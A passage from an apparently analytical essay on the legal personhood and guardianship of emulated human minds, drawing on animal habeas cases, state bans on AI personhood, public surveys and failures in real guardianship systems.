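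A mock trial sets no precedent, and an audience that has just heard a machine plead for its life may vote differently from a real jury. But the ground on which BINA48 lost seems realistic. McMenamin did not need to decide whether it was conscious, because it lacked the standing to bring the case. The suspension also matters, because an instance that loses its case can try again if its mind state survives. Keeping stored data intact during an appeal would cost a host very little.

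In the 2005 sequel, BINA48 has lost its California appeals and moved itself to a second Exabit computer in Florida. There it invokes the Thirteenth and Fourteenth Amendments to the US Constitution, which ban slavery and guarantee equal protection. Natale (2007) records that the two judges split. One, David Silverman, thought that machines could not expect to win in court until voters changed their minds about machines.

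In 2012 a federal court in California threw out a suit on behalf of five SeaWorld orcas, holding that the Thirteenth Amendment protects only humans, even though its ban on slavery does not use the word "person". That wording might help an emulated human, who would still have to persuade a court that a copy of a human counts as human.

### Happy the elephant

Courts have faced a similar question about Happy, an Asian elephant who had lived at the Bronx Zoo since the 1970s. In an experiment published in 2006, she repeatedly touched a mark on her head that she could see only in a mirror, which many researchers take as a sign of self-awareness. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an advocacy group, sought a writ of habeas corpus for her, a court order that requires a jailer to justify holding someone. The group wanted her moved to a sanctuary.

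In 2022 New York's highest court refused, by five votes to two, to grant habeas corpus to an elephant named Happy. The majority accepted that elephants are intelligent and deserve good care, but held that habeas corpus protects the liberty of human beings. It added that animals cannot take on legal duties, that a ruling for Happy would call into question the ownership of pets, farm animals and laboratory animals, and that the legislature should decide on any change of this size.

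Judge Rowan Wilson, dissenting, pointed out that judges had used habeas corpus to help enslaved people, wives and children when the law gave them few rights or none. He thought the court should decide whether the confinement of Happy, a zoo elephant, was cruel enough to justify the writ, and that it could do so without calling her a person. Judge Jenny Rivera also dissented. She stressed the evidence that elephants are autonomous and argued that captivity denied Happy the life of an elephant.

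An emulated human would have a stronger case than Happy on some of these points. It could understand a duty, keep a promise and pay damages out of its earnings, so the majority's argument about duties would not apply to it. A ruling in favour of the first few instances would disrupt little, though that would change if whole industries came to depend on them. The requirement of being human would remain, and the instance would have to argue about what "human" means, though Wilson's approach would let a judge avoid that question.

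An instance would also have trouble with the remedy habeas corpus offers, which is release from confinement. In 2015 another New York court refused habeas corpus for a chimpanzee named Kiko because his lawyers asked to move him to another place of confinement rather than release him. An instance could only ask for a similar transfer, since it can't leave one machine without going to another.

Liebman reports that American courts have so far rejected every claim that an animal is a legal person, though a few courts abroad have accepted one. The usual advice, which McMenamin and New York's judges both give, is to take the question to the legislature. Several state legislatures have already decided it.

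### Statutes that deny personhood to AI

AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) lists four states that had enacted laws against AI personhood by 1 September 2026: Utah, Idaho, North Dakota and Tennessee. None of these laws mentions emulated minds. Liebman's account of the hearings in Idaho and Utah suggests that legislators there were mostly worried about rivers, farm animals and robots.

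Utah's law, which took effect in May 2024, is the most elaborate. The Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) bars courts, legislatures and rule-making agencies in the state from granting legal personhood to, or recognizing it in, eleven kinds of entity. These include "artificial intelligence", "an inanimate object", the weather, and any member of a taxonomic domain that is not a human being. The chapter defines a human being as a member of *Homo sapiens* but does not define "artificial intelligence".

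A lawyer for an emulated human could argue that its intelligence is natural and only its hardware is artificial. The taxonomic domain category would not apply, because software does not belong to one. *The Outline of Personhood Law Regarding Artificial Intelligences and Emulated Human Entities* (Muzyka, 2014) already lists the two separately in its title. But a judge would probably read "artificial intelligence" in its everyday sense, as any software that thinks. The sponsor's summary, that the bill identifies personhood "as a human being, and that's it", would not help an emulated human that has no human body.

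In January 2025, the Nonhuman Rights Project challenged Utah's law as vague and unconstitutional (*Complaint for Declaratory Relief*, 2025). Liebman reports that the trial court dismissed the case that May as unsuitable for a court to decide, so the dismissal doesn't clarify what "artificial intelligence" means.

Idaho passed the first of these laws, in 2022. Under the Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023), "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects shall not be granted personhood". The law defines none of these terms. The first draft said "animals", and its sponsor added "nonhuman" a few days later, apparently because humans are also animals. The law forbids only *granting* personhood, so an instance that claimed to be its dead original could argue that it was already a person and needed no grant. Utah also bans *recognising* personhood, which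 would block that argument.

North Dakota and Tennessee took a milder approach, changing the definition of "person" in their statutes. Under the North Dakota Century Code, the term "does not include environmental elements, artificial intelligence, an animal, or an inanimate object". The code's *Other general definitions* also define an "individual" as a human being. This would probably exclude an emulated human from statutes that refer to persons. But Liebman stresses that North Dakota, unlike Idaho and Utah, did not forbid anyone to grant personhood. AI Frontiers describes all four laws as bans, which obscures that difference.

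Tennessee's April 2026 law covers emulated minds most clearly. According to the bill tracker FastDemocracy, "person" in this law excludes artificial intelligence, a computer algorithm, "a software program, computer hardware, or any type of machine". An emulated mind is a software program on any reading, so arguing that its intelligence is natural would not help. The law firm Orrick reports that the exclusion also applies to the terms "human being", "life" and "natural person".

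More states may follow. Oklahoma's House passed a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. Ohio's *H. B. No. 469* would define AI as "any software, machine, or system capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions". Few judges would be likely to exempt an emulated mind from this definition on the ground that emulating is not simulating.

State bans on AI personhood change little at present, since no AI is a legal person. A state also cannot decide for federal courts what the Thirteenth Amendment means, and a legislature can repeal its own ban. But a host could run its instances on servers in a state whose law suits it.

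The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) criticizes the laws because none of them expires or requires a review when the science changes. It suggests a ten-year limit or a review triggered by a scientific body. A simpler fix for emulated minds would be for each state to exclude software copied from a particular human brain from its definition of artificial intelligence, and to decide separately how to treat that software.

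### Protection without personhood

An emulated mind may not need to be a legal person to be protected. American states began protecting animals from cruelty in 1821 and still treat them as property. Many of these laws now protect animals for their own sake, and they coexist with Idaho's and Utah's bans on animal personhood. A state could presumably also make it a crime to cause emulated minds pain. At hearings on Utah's ban, one supporter said the state already had ways to protect animals, and a senator thought the state could give the Great Salt Lake rights without calling it a person.

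This route also avoids some problems. AI Frontiers warns that a company could make huge numbers of digital persons and control their votes. Chesterman fears that companies would blame their mistakes on artificial persons that own nothing. The legal scholar Nadia Banteka proposes that the more autonomous an AI is, the fewer rights and duties it should have, so that its developers stay liable. *Examining Batenka's Legal Personhood Framework for Models*, a forum post about her proposal, objects that this would make the most capable minds choose between being property and being deleted. Her proposal would be perverse for emulated minds, because the instances most like human adults would get the least protection.

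Personhood need not free companies from liability. Employers regularly pay for harm that their employees cause at work, even though the employees are persons. A legislature could give an instance rights and still make its host liable for damage the instance causes.

The animal model permits too much. A dog's owner may sell it, breed from it, put it to work and have a vet kill it painlessly, and breaks cruelty law only by making it suffer without good reason. A host with the same freedom could copy an instance, search its memories and delete it, as long as none of this hurt it. Almost all the harms that emulated minds are vulnerable to would be legal. Cruelty laws also generally leave enforcement to public officials, so a mistreated instance could not sue if they did nothing.

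Kurki's theory suggests a compromise in which a legislature could give instances the passive incidents of legal personhood that matter most to them, such as standing, protection from deletion and not being property, but withhold the vote. AI Frontiers similarly separates narrow legal statuses from full citizenship. This looks better than treating instances fully as persons or as property, because it addresses ownership directly without giving political power to whoever makes the most copies. Utah would probably have to change its law first, since it defines legal personhood as having a person's legal rights and obligations, and a court might decide that granting even some of them is not allowed.

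### What the public thinks

A legislature would also need voters to agree. Martínez and Winter (2021), in *Protecting sentient artificial intelligence*, surveyed American adults about AI that can feel pleasure and pain, telling them to assume it exists. They recruited 1,069 people through an online platform, in a sample meant to represent the population, and dropped eight who failed a simple multiplication question.

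The participants first rated nine groups from 0 to 100 on how much the legal system protects their welfare and how much it should. They then said whether each group includes at least some "persons" and whether it should be able to sue in at least some cases. The percentages below combine those who accepted each proposition with those who leaned towards it.

| Group | Protection now (0–100) | Protection wanted (0–100) | Includes some persons | Should be able to sue |
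|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentient AI | 24 | 50 | 33% | 35% |
| Non-human animals | 41 | 73 | 48% | 48% |
| The environment | 40 | 85 | 54% | 61% |
| Corporations | 80 | 48 | 54% | 67% |
| Humans in the jurisdiction | 62 | 94 | 91% | 91% |

Sentient AI ranked last of nine groups on personhood and the right to sue, and second to last, above corporations, on how much protection people wanted for it. But people wanted about twice as much protection for it as they thought it had. This fits the animal model fairly well, since many people would like the law to protect sentient AI but far fewer would let it sue. Liberals were more willing than conservatives to support protection and personhood, but their views on lawsuits did not clearly differ.

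Law professors were no more supportive. In an earlier survey that Martínez and Winter cite, just over a third of 500 law professors in the English-speaking world saw a reasonable legal basis for letting a sentient AI sue.

These answers date from 2021, before most people had talked to a chatbot, and opinion may have changed since. They are also a rough guide to opinion about emulated minds, because the participants knew only that the AI could feel pleasure and pain. Nobody asked them about a copy of someone they knew, such as a husband or wife, that had that person's memories.

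## Who could act for an emulated mind, and with what powers?

A right to sue is of little use to an instance that can't file papers, pay a lawyer or check what its host says about the law. Someone outside the machine would have to act for it. Existing law provides for several kinds of representative, all meant for humans and their property, so applying them to an emulated mind means arguing by analogy. They differ most in whether the representative carries out the person's decisions or makes decisions for them.

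### Six kinds of representative

The rules below are typical of American law, though names and details vary by state. California, for instance, calls the guardian of an adult a conservator.

| Representative | Who appoints it | What it may decide | Whom it answers to | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian | A court; parents can nominate one for a child in a will | Personal matters such as home, care and medical treatment | The court, usually through yearly reports | The child comes of age, the adult regains capacity, the ward dies, or the court removes the guardian |
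| Guardian ad litem | The court hearing a case | How to run that case for the ward, or what to recommend to the judge | That court | The case ends |
| Next friend | Usually a volunteer, whom the court can refuse | How to bring and run one lawsuit | The court hearing it | The case ends, or the person can act alone |
| Conservator | A court | Money and property | The court, through regular accounts | As for a guardian |
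| Trustee | Whoever sets up the trust | How to invest and spend the trust's property, under its terms | The beneficiaries, who can sue | The trust ends, or the trustee resigns or a court removes it |
| Chosen lawyer | The client | Legal tactics; the client sets the goals and decides whether to settle | The client and professional regulators | The work is done, the client dismisses the lawyer, or the lawyer withdraws |

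An emulated adult would usually do best with a lawyer it chooses, who must follow its instructions. BINA48, the fictional computer in the mock trials, saves $88,000 for its second case by answering questions online, according to the brief in Terasem Movement's *The Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness* (2006). But software that the law treats as property cannot make the contract needed to hire a lawyer.

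A next friend, someone who goes to court on behalf of a person who can't, could act for an emulated mind. In *Whitmore v. Arkansas* (1990), the US Supreme Court held that a next friend must explain why the real party cannot appear, and it listed inaccessibility as a possible reason, separate from mental incompetence. An instance on a locked server would be inaccessible. The Court also refused to let Whitmore, a prisoner on death row, appeal for another prisoner who had decided not to, because the other man was competent to decide. The same limit would protect competent emulated minds from unwanted help.

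Courts might not allow next friends for software. In 2018 a federal appeals court held that a macaque could not sue through a next friend. It also criticised the campaign group PETA, which had brought the case, for settling its own part of the dispute and then trying to drop the appeal.

One advantage of a trustee is that the original can choose one before the scan. Christopher Sega, a lawyer writing in the same Terasem Movement journal, advises people who plan to have their bodies frozen to put their property in a trust in a state that lets trusts last for centuries. A similar trust could pay for an instance's lawyers and computing time, but a beneficiary who is not a legal person can't sue a dishonest trustee. For pet trusts, the Uniform Trust Code, a model law that many states have adopted, solves this problem by letting the owner or a court name someone to enforce the trust. The original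 could ask for the same arrangement, but a court might have to interpret the rule broadly to allow it.

### Dependence is not incapacity

Guardians and conservators take decisions away from people. An emulated adult could object that this is unjustified when its only problem is that someone else controls the machine it runs on.

England's Mental Capacity Act 2005 supports this objection. It presumes that every adult has capacity and requires a separate assessment for each decision. Someone who challenges a person's capacity must show that an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain makes the person unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it or communicate a decision. An instance can do all four things while its host controls the power supply. If the host cuts off the instance's speech, the instance can no longer communicate, but the cause is the host's conduct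 and the remedy is to reconnect the instance.

Martin's *Three Prong Bundle Theory* proposes a test meant for digital minds as well as humans. An entity passes if some series of physically possible and lawful actions would enable it to understand a right and exercise it voluntarily. The understanding requirement is sensible, because people don't need legal training to have rights, but the requirement of voluntary exercise could wrongly exclude an emulated mind. If the host owns the mind state, the instance may be able to leave only by taking the host's property, which is unlawful. It could therefore fail the test because of the ownership it wants to challenge.

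Martin bases the test on *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Department of Health* (1990), about a woman left permanently unconscious by a car crash. The Supreme Court said that she could not make an informed choice to exercise a right to refuse treatment, and that only a surrogate could exercise it for her. Incapacity therefore affects who makes the choice, but doesn't imply that the patient has no rights.

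Under Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006), people with disabilities have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and states must give them access to the support they need to use it. Safeguards must ensure that any measure affecting the use of this capacity respects the person's will and preferences, is free of conflicts of interest and undue influence, lasts as short a time as possible and is open to regular independent review. In 2014 the committee that monitors the convention told states to replace substitute decision-making with supported decision-making, in which helpers explain options and communicate choices but cannot overrule the person. However, Canada and Australia reserved the right to keep substitute decision-makers in some cases, and the United States has never ratified the convention.

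The convention was written to protect humans, but its reasoning also fits an emulated adult well, because much of the person's difficulty comes from surroundings that other people could change. Texas has allowed supported decision-making agreements since 2015. In these agreements, an adult with a disability names a supporter who may gather information, explain it and communicate the adult's decisions. An instance could name someone to check the date, read it the text of a law, or find out whether another host would accept it.

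Support would not stop a host from threatening to pause the instance unless it signs. English law has a remedy for similar coercion. In a 2012 case about an elderly couple whose son was accused of bullying them, the Court of Appeal confirmed that the High Court can protect adults who have capacity but whose free choice has been undermined by coercion. The judge can make orders against the coercer without overriding the victim's decisions. This looks like a better starting point for emulated adults than guardianship, because it restrains the host.

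An emulated mind should be able to choose its own lawyer even while its capacity is in dispute. The conservatorship of the singer Britney Spears shows the danger of denying that choice. In 2008 a California court gave her father control of her affairs and held that she lacked the capacity to hire her own lawyer. For much of the next 13 years she recorded and performed while other people managed the income. A judge let her choose a lawyer in 2021, and the conservatorship ended four months later. An emulated mind that earned money for its host would face the same danger.

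### Which emulations would still need a guardian?

Some instances would need more than support. A newly started one might wake up confused, with no body it recognises and perhaps with the original's death as its last memory. Sebastian Sethe, a lawyer who writes in the Terasem Movement journal, treats the newly digitised brain as a "posthuman child", for whom parents decide until it matures. He thinks different abilities mature gradually and at different times, and notes that the law already lets some children make medical decisions before they can vote.

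The idea of task-specific competence is useful, but a healthy emulation of a 50-year-old would be disoriented rather than immature. A guardian appointed for a fixed period, with power only to stop anything irreversible, would be enough. The appointment should expire unless someone proves that the instance still lacks capacity.

The length of an emergency order would have to be measured on the instance's own clock. At a thousand times human speed, which Hanson thinks typical, a 60-day order would last 164 years for the instance, and a guardian who spent an hour reading its file would leave it waiting for about six weeks. The host must slow the instance to human speed until the guardian has finished, or the guardian must also be an emulated mind, which would depend on a host of its own.

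A damaged emulation might need a guardian for as long as it existed. Sandberg told Live Science that flawed early scans could produce brain-damaged emulations that people would have a duty to care for. In Gizmodo he added that an emulation might have rights but be unable to express its wishes, or might have an existence not worth experiencing. He asked whether anyone should then switch it off or store it indefinitely. Doctors can't store a dying human indefinitely, but a guardian could order an emulation paused if it is suffering and engineers have a realistic chance of repairing it later. Someone must be responsible for reviewing the pause, or it could go on forever.

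Even a fully working emulation of a mouse could never instruct a lawyer or approve a supporter. It would need a permanent guardian with narrower powers, mainly to prevent suffering and refuse harmful experiments. The same could apply to a human emulation so incomplete that it had feelings but no language.

### From appointment to removal

A guardianship case normally starts when someone applies to a court. An instance may have nobody outside who knows it exists, so the law would need a trigger that does not depend on an application. The simplest is to require the host to register every instance when it starts. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) describes how a human's legal identity begins with the registration of a birth and ends with a death certificate. Registering an instance could automatically lead to a first interview with an independent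 assessor, and a court would appoint a guardian only if the assessor found a lasting impairment. A later request to edit the instance, or a sudden change in its behaviour, should trigger another assessment.

The assessor could not trust an interview the host had arranged. A host could start 50 copies, coach each one differently and present the one that gave the best answers. If it wanted a guardian appointed who would approve its plans, it could present a copy it had deliberately confused. The assessor would therefore need to examine the instance on a machine outside the host's control, running at a comfortable speed, and compare it with a mind state that an independent body had stored before the dispute.

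Choosing the guardian would be difficult because the people who know the instance best may profit from it. The host and its staff, investors and contractors should be ineligible, as should heirs who might inherit the mind state. A living original would understand the instance's past but might want to keep its memories secret. Another instance of the same mind would understand it even better, but the two could compete for the same job or house. A professional with no stake in the outcome would be safer, provided the court sets the fee, because a guardian whom the host paid for each approval would have an incentive to approve.

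A guardian would also need powers that human guardians rarely have:

- *Access to logs.* The guardian should see when anyone has started, paused, copied, read or edited the instance. A host could falsify these records, so an outsider would have to be able to check them.
- *A private channel.* The host should not be able to listen to conversations or punish the instance for them. The guardian could tell the instance a new fact at each meeting and ask for it at the next, which would expose a host that had simply restored an earlier state. It would not expose a host that had searched the mind state for the answer.
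- *A veto over copying and editing.* The host must wait for an answer, and silence must count as refusal. An objection after the event would be too late, since the copy would already be a person.
- *Power to sue.* The guardian should be able to ask for an emergency order within hours and obtain the stored mind state as evidence.
- *Independent funds.* A trust from the original might pay for one instance. A levy on all hosts would work better for instances whose originals were poor, and would keep any single host from cutting off the money.

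A guardian should hold these powers only when the instance can't use them itself. A competent instance should have the logs, the channel and the veto in its own name, with a lawyer or supporter to help it use them.

A guardian's appointment should end when the instance recovers, or when a court finds neglect, dishonesty or a new conflict of interest. The instance must be able to request the guardian's removal without the guardian's permission. The court should also name a successor when it appoints the guardian, because a gap between guardians could leave nobody to refuse on the instance's behalf. Chomanski doubts that a centralised body with a monopoly on protection would provide it reliably, and cites the poor results of child protection services.

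### Best interests or the instance's own wishes?

A guardian can apply a best-interests standard, choosing what would be best for the ward, or a substituted-judgment standard, choosing what the ward would have chosen if competent. In *Cruzan*, the US Supreme Court let Missouri require clear and convincing evidence of a patient's wishes before her parents could stop her tube feeding. Her parents later found more witnesses to her wishes, and a state judge let them stop it. English law partly combines the two standards by requiring anyone who judges a person's best interests to consider that person's past and present wishes, beliefs and values.

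Substituted judgment, in which a guardian decides as the person would have decided, seems to suit emulated minds. If a mind state from before the damage survives, the guardian could run it and ask. But that would create another person, who would be answering about someone else's life and might want to keep running afterwards. A guardian could also rerun the saved state until it gave a convenient answer, as an unscrupulous host could. Written instructions from the original person are safer evidence, although that person had never lived on a server and may not have foreseen the choice.

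Whoever shapes the mind can also corrupt either standard. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that developers could train AI systems to express a preference for servitude or to deny that they are sentient. A host could do something similar by editing an instance, and a guardian using substituted judgment would then carry out the host's wishes in the instance's name. Guardians should therefore give little weight to preferences that appeared after an unauthorised edit.

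It may be best for a guardian to follow the instance's earlier wishes when there is good evidence of them, and to act in its best interests when there isn't. An animal-like emulation never had wishes about its legal position, so its guardian can consider only its best interests. A guardian who is unsure about an irreversible step, such as deletion, should choose a pause or a backup instead, so that the decision can still be made later.

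### Parents and rivers as models

Guardianship of minors is a familiar model that gives the guardian positive duties. New York law, for example, treats a child as neglected if a parent who can afford it fails to supply adequate food, clothing or shelter and the child suffers or is in imminent danger as a result. An instance would instead need power, computing time and safe storage for its mind state. A host with a parent's duties could not switch off a ward just because it had stopped being profitable.

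But copying parental power would give that power to the wrong people. Sethe argues for letting parents decide because the child's genes come from them, they have evolved to care about its welfare, and they invest in its upbringing. A company could say that it had created an emulated mind and invested in it, yet have no affection for it. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 participants, who mostly expected companies to lead the production of digital minds in the first decade. If they are right, the maker would often also be the host.

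Sethe suggests dividing parental rights among several contributors, much as inventors share credit for a patent, and he gives more weight to educating the new mind than to paying for its construction. This would at least prevent one company from holding every right. He also makes a worse proposal, which he calls "indentured childhood", that the mind should work off the cost of its creation before its full release. The host would set the debt, control the work and have a reason to delay the finding of maturity. For an instance that can't change hosts, this would closely resemble debt bondage.

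The Whanganui River in New Zealand has a more balanced arrangement. A 2017 Act made the river a legal person under the name Te Awa Tupua. Two people act for the river through an office called Te Pou Tupua, one nominated by the Māori tribes with interests in the river and the other by the Crown. They must protect the river's health and wellbeing. The river also owns the parts of its bed that the Crown once owned, and the government provided a NZ$30 million fund to support it.

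An emulated mind could use several parts of this model. It could have two representatives, one nominated by the instance, or by an association of emulated minds if the instance is unable to choose, and the other by a court. A host would then have to capture both. Property and a separate fund would let the representatives act without the host's permission.

The analogy with the river fails where the ward can speak, since nobody expects a river to dismiss its representatives or hire a lawyer against them. Alexander and colleagues argue that the legal person in such cases is strictly an organisation of humans with rights and duties concerning the river, distinct from the river itself. Many Māori would reject this separation, and the Act describes Te Awa Tupua as a living whole. But if lawmakers gave an emulated mind the kind of status Alexander and colleagues describe, a committee could hold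 the rights and manage the instance as an object. The law should recognise the instance itself as the holder of the rights and make its representatives answer to it.

### Proposals for AI since 2025

Few recent proposals would provide a guardian in the ordinary sense. Proposals for representing AI systems have mostly been meant to give injured humans someone to sue. Caviola and Saad reported in 2025 that, to their knowledge, no government or international body had a plan for digital minds.

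*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) comes closest to proposing a guardian. It contrasts an owner, who may sell, alter or destroy an AI, with a guardian, who owes the AI a duty of care and links it to the legal system. It argues that neither is enough, because an AI can outlive its owner or lose its guardian and become an "orphan" that still causes harm. It proposes a default legal status that lets courts impose sanctions on the AI directly.

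Emulated minds would have the same orphan problem, but for them the greater danger would be that nobody protects them. A default status would help only if it included protection from harm and the right to a new guardian, as well as liability. Guardians who also had to pay for damage their wards caused would have a conflict of interest, because they might keep the wards isolated regardless of what the wards wanted.

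*Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) proposes putting an AI in an operating company owned by a holding company that a natural person controls. The holding company would keep formal liability, a veto and the power to shut the AI down. The paper presents this as a foundation for cooperation and argues that wrongly ignoring a being's moral status could be much worse than wrongly recognising it. However, it deliberately leaves out the AI's own interests, and the person in control has no duty to protect them. A host could run the holding company, call itself the responsible human and keep every power that a guardian ought to limit. The structure might be used to hold an instance's money, but it would need an independent board that owed its duties to the instance and had no power to delete it.

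### A host asks for 1,000 copies

Suppose a scanning fault leaves Ruth, an emulated engineer, able to design circuits but unable to understand that a copy of her would be a separate person. She thinks copying would just let her get more done. An assessor finds that she has capacity to decide about her daily work but not about copying, and a court appoints a guardian for that decision only.

Ruth's host asks to run 1,000 copies of her for a year and then delete them. It offers her 5 per cent of the profits, and she is keen.

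A guardian who owed a duty only to Ruth might agree. The money would pay for her computing time and perhaps a repair, and she wouldn't be one of those deleted. Ordinary guardianship law would offer the copies little protection, because they don't exist yet and have no representative. This gap is serious because the decision would create 1,000 people with the same impairment, put them to work without valid consent and set the date of their deaths. The law would have to give the guardian a duty to the prospective copies as well as to Ruth.

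A guardian with that duty should refuse, because neither standard gives a good reason to approve. Ruth is enthusiastic because she misunderstands what copying is, and the copies would gain nothing that justifies the planned deletion. Even if the original had written before the scan that she would happily be copied, she would presumably have been imagining healthy copies that could decide for themselves. The guardian could still approve a stored backup that nobody may run except to replace Ruth after an accident.

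If engineers think they can repair the fault, the guardian should postpone the decision until Ruth can make it. The delay would cost the host some profit, but a year's lost profit is not a reason to override her.

The host might improve the offer by dropping the deletion, paying the copies and letting each one stop working. At the prices in Hanson's example, keeping all 1,000 running at a thousandth of full speed would cost about $10 a year in total, so the host would have little basis for objecting to the expense. Supervision would cost more, since spending an hour a month with each copy would take 1,000 hours a month, the work of about six full-time guardians. Even with the better offer, the copies couldn't consent while the impairment lasted, and the guardian should refuse the arrangement.

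### If the copies disagree

Suppose the repair works and Ruth is competent again, so her guardian's authority ends. She agrees to the better offer, and the 1,000 copies start work. After three months, 300 want to continue and 700 want to stop.

The copies have had separate experiences and have become separate people, so 300 can go on working and 700 can stop. For most purposes, nobody needs to find out which group is right. Ruth's agreement does not bind the 700, who would each need to consent for themselves.

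A guardian should not simply follow a majority vote, because that would give the host a reason to make copies that would vote its way. If the vote were 700 to 300 against the host, the host could make 401 more copies of one contented worker and win by 701 to 700.

Some choices do affect everyone, however. If one copy lets researchers read its early memories, it exposes memories that all the others share. If the original left $1 million in trust for "my emulation", an equal division would leave Ruth and her 1,000 copies with about $999 each. In Live Science, Sandberg asked whether copies should start with equal shares of the original's property and what inactive backups should get. A sensible rule would protect the existing instance's property when anyone makes a copy, and require the host to fund the new copies. For shared memories, any copy's refusal should stand unless a court finds a strong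 reason to overrule it.

One representative could not argue both sides of such a dispute. Competent copies could hire different lawyers, but if the fault had never been repaired and a host had made the copies illegally, the court would have to appoint separate guardians ad litem for groups whose interests conflicted and ask each guardian to report any objections from individual copies.

Disagreement among impaired copies would also be useful evidence, because they began with the same memories and character. If 250 became distressed and 750 did not, their guardians should look for a difference in how the host had treated them. The split would show that no single answer to "what would Ruth have wanted?" fits all of them. Unanimity would be weaker evidence than it seems, because if all 1,000 say they are happy to work, they may be repeating a judgment that Ruth had already formed, or one that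 the host had edited into the mind state before copying it.

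## What if the guardian or regulator fails?

The example of Ruth assumed a conscientious guardian, who refused a bad offer. A lazy guardian might have signed it unread, and a dishonest one might have asked for a cut. Chomanski assumes that the people who protect emulated minds will be about as selfish and ill-informed as the people who run them, and he looks for arrangements that could work anyway.

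### The genie's offer

Chomanski imagines a remote-controlled device hidden in a person's body that can change their moods, intelligence and personality, or kill them instantly. A genie offers a man named Balthasar the chance to turn a frozen embryo, which would otherwise probably never develop, into a child with good prospects of a decent life. The genie will implant the device, give Balthasar sole control of it and disappear.

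In one version of the story, everyone in Balthasar's world always does what justice requires. Chomanski thinks Balthasar may accept the genie's offer, and that the genie may make it without vetting or supervising him. In the other version, people are thoroughly selfish and often enjoy causing pain. Accepting would then be wrong, and appointing inspectors wouldn't help, because the inspectors would be just as cruel.

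The child is equally vulnerable in both worlds, so Chomanski concludes that vulnerability alone does not make it wrong to create an emulated mind. Whether it is wrong depends on how others are likely to use their power over that mind. Most real people are neither saints nor sadists and mainly look after themselves, so whether anyone may create emulated minds depends on institutions that give people selfish reasons to treat those minds well.

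Some philosophers would dispute Chomanski's verdict on the just world. In the republican tradition, which Philip Pettit did much to revive, a person is unfree if someone else can interfere with them at will, even if that person never does. On this view, the child has a complaint against even a perfectly kind Balthasar. If the republicans are right, the law should limit the host's power however decent the host is, whereas on Chomanski's view a reliably decent host is enough.

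### Why distrust the inspectors too?

Chomanski rejects leaving creators unrestricted. He also rejects banning emulation, because a ban would give up any benefits and could feed a black market. Licensing creators, monitoring them and punishing abuse would be a compromise, but people would have to do each of these jobs. Some philosophers have proposed licences for parents, and Christopher Freiman objects that politics would shape the standards more than evidence about parenting. Chomanski expects politics to shape licences for creating emulated minds in the same way, especially if such minds bring their makers money or prestige. He makes a similar objection to Sandberg's proposal for strict privacy, encryption and legal control of the hardware, arguing that any distrust of ordinary people with power over emulated minds should extend to the ordinary people who would write and enforce those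 protections.

This is a good reason not to rely on anyone's goodwill, but it understates the difference between hosts and inspectors. A host earns more by working an instance harder. A salaried inspector does not, and is more likely to fail by missing the abuse or not bothering to look.

### How well do existing protectors do?

Chomanski says that several studies found no effect of mandatory reporting and child protection investigations on children's wellbeing. One that he cites, *Is child protective services effective?* (Russell, Kerwin and Halverson, 2018), used a year of case records from 2010–11 to compare families at similar levels of risk who had and had not received services. It found that services had no observable effect on whether investigators later confirmed further maltreatment.

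That result is narrower than Chomanski's summary, since repeat maltreatment is only one part of a child's wellbeing. Caseworkers may also be more likely to notice new abuse in families they already visit, which could hide a benefit. *Outcomes following child welfare services* (2020), a review of seven areas of children's lives, found no robust evidence that contact with these services makes outcomes worse. The research gives little assurance that the services work, but it doesn't support abolishing them.

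Recent audits suggest that child welfare agencies have neglected some of the children in their charge. WVPE's *Thousands of foster kids under state guardianship not being monitored, audit finds* (2026) reports that the Michigan agency responsible for children whose parents have lost their rights had not monitored over half of its wards. The department in charge disputes this, saying local offices and private agencies shared the work. Utah legislative auditors reviewed more than 23,000 reports of child abuse and neglect and found that caseworkers had failed to meet the state's 24-hour standard for seeing the child, according to KSL NewsRadio (2026).

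Research ethics boards, which approve studies on human subjects, might be a better model for laboratories that create emulated minds, but it is unclear how well they work. Chomanski cites one very critical assessment of their record and three papers that found no workable way to measure whether they protect anyone.

His third example is the US Animal Welfare Act. He notes that it excludes farm animals, rats and mice, although researchers use rats and mice most. He also cites scholars who say officials underenforce the Act, and one who argues it harms animals overall. The exclusions are the most worrying problem for emulations. If legislators copied them, the law would not protect an emulated mouse, which could well be among the first emulated mammals.

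Court-appointed guardians are a closer comparison because they hold power over one particular person. In *Guardianships* (2010), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined 20 closed cases in which guardians stole or improperly obtained $5.4 million from 158 people. Courts had screened the guardians inadequately in 6 of the cases and failed to supervise them in 12. Investigators also applied for certification in four states under two invented identities, one with bad credit and the other with a dead person's Social Security number, and met the requirements every time. GAO chose cases where wrongdoing was already established, and states that didn't require fingerprint checks or lengthy training, so these results can't show how common abuse is. Teaster, Wood and colleagues (2022), in *Literature Review of Guardianship Abuse and Fraud*, found no reliable estimate, which GAO (2016)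 attributed to a lack of data, including on the number of guardians.

Supervision can fail even without theft. The Minnesota Office of the Legislative Auditor reviewed 62 cases for *Guardianship of Adults* (2025) and found that guardians had filed only 74 of 260 annual reports on time. A late report doesn't prove mistreatment, but these reports were often the court's only information about the ward. Judges removed just one of these guardians for poor performance. Another ignored repeated demands for a report until a judge issued an arrest warrant, and was still the ward's sole guardian almost a year later. The courts relied mainly on complaints from wards or people who knew them, but an instance could hardly complain if its host controlled its messages.

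Judges hesitate to remove a bad guardian when they have no replacement. Flatwater Free Press' *Woman charged with theft remained the court-appointed guardian* describes a private guardian in Nebraska who still had authority over at least 25 people more than a month after her arrest. State law did not require her removal. *No capacity*, from the same outlet, reports that she still had six wards nearly five months after the arrest. It also reports that the state's public guardian had initially turned down 98 per cent of appointments in a year, mostly because its staff had full caseloads.

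Chomanski concludes from poor records like these that centralised monopolies are the wrong model. The Minnesota auditors, who studied only private guardians, concluded the opposite and asked the legislature to create a central body to oversee them. The guardianship cases support Chomanski's argument for letting people choose their protector better than the argument for private provision, since private guardians failed too. None of these wards could simply dismiss a guardian and hire another, and the best lesson from their cases is that a protected person needs some way to leave a guardian who fails them.

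### Protection agencies

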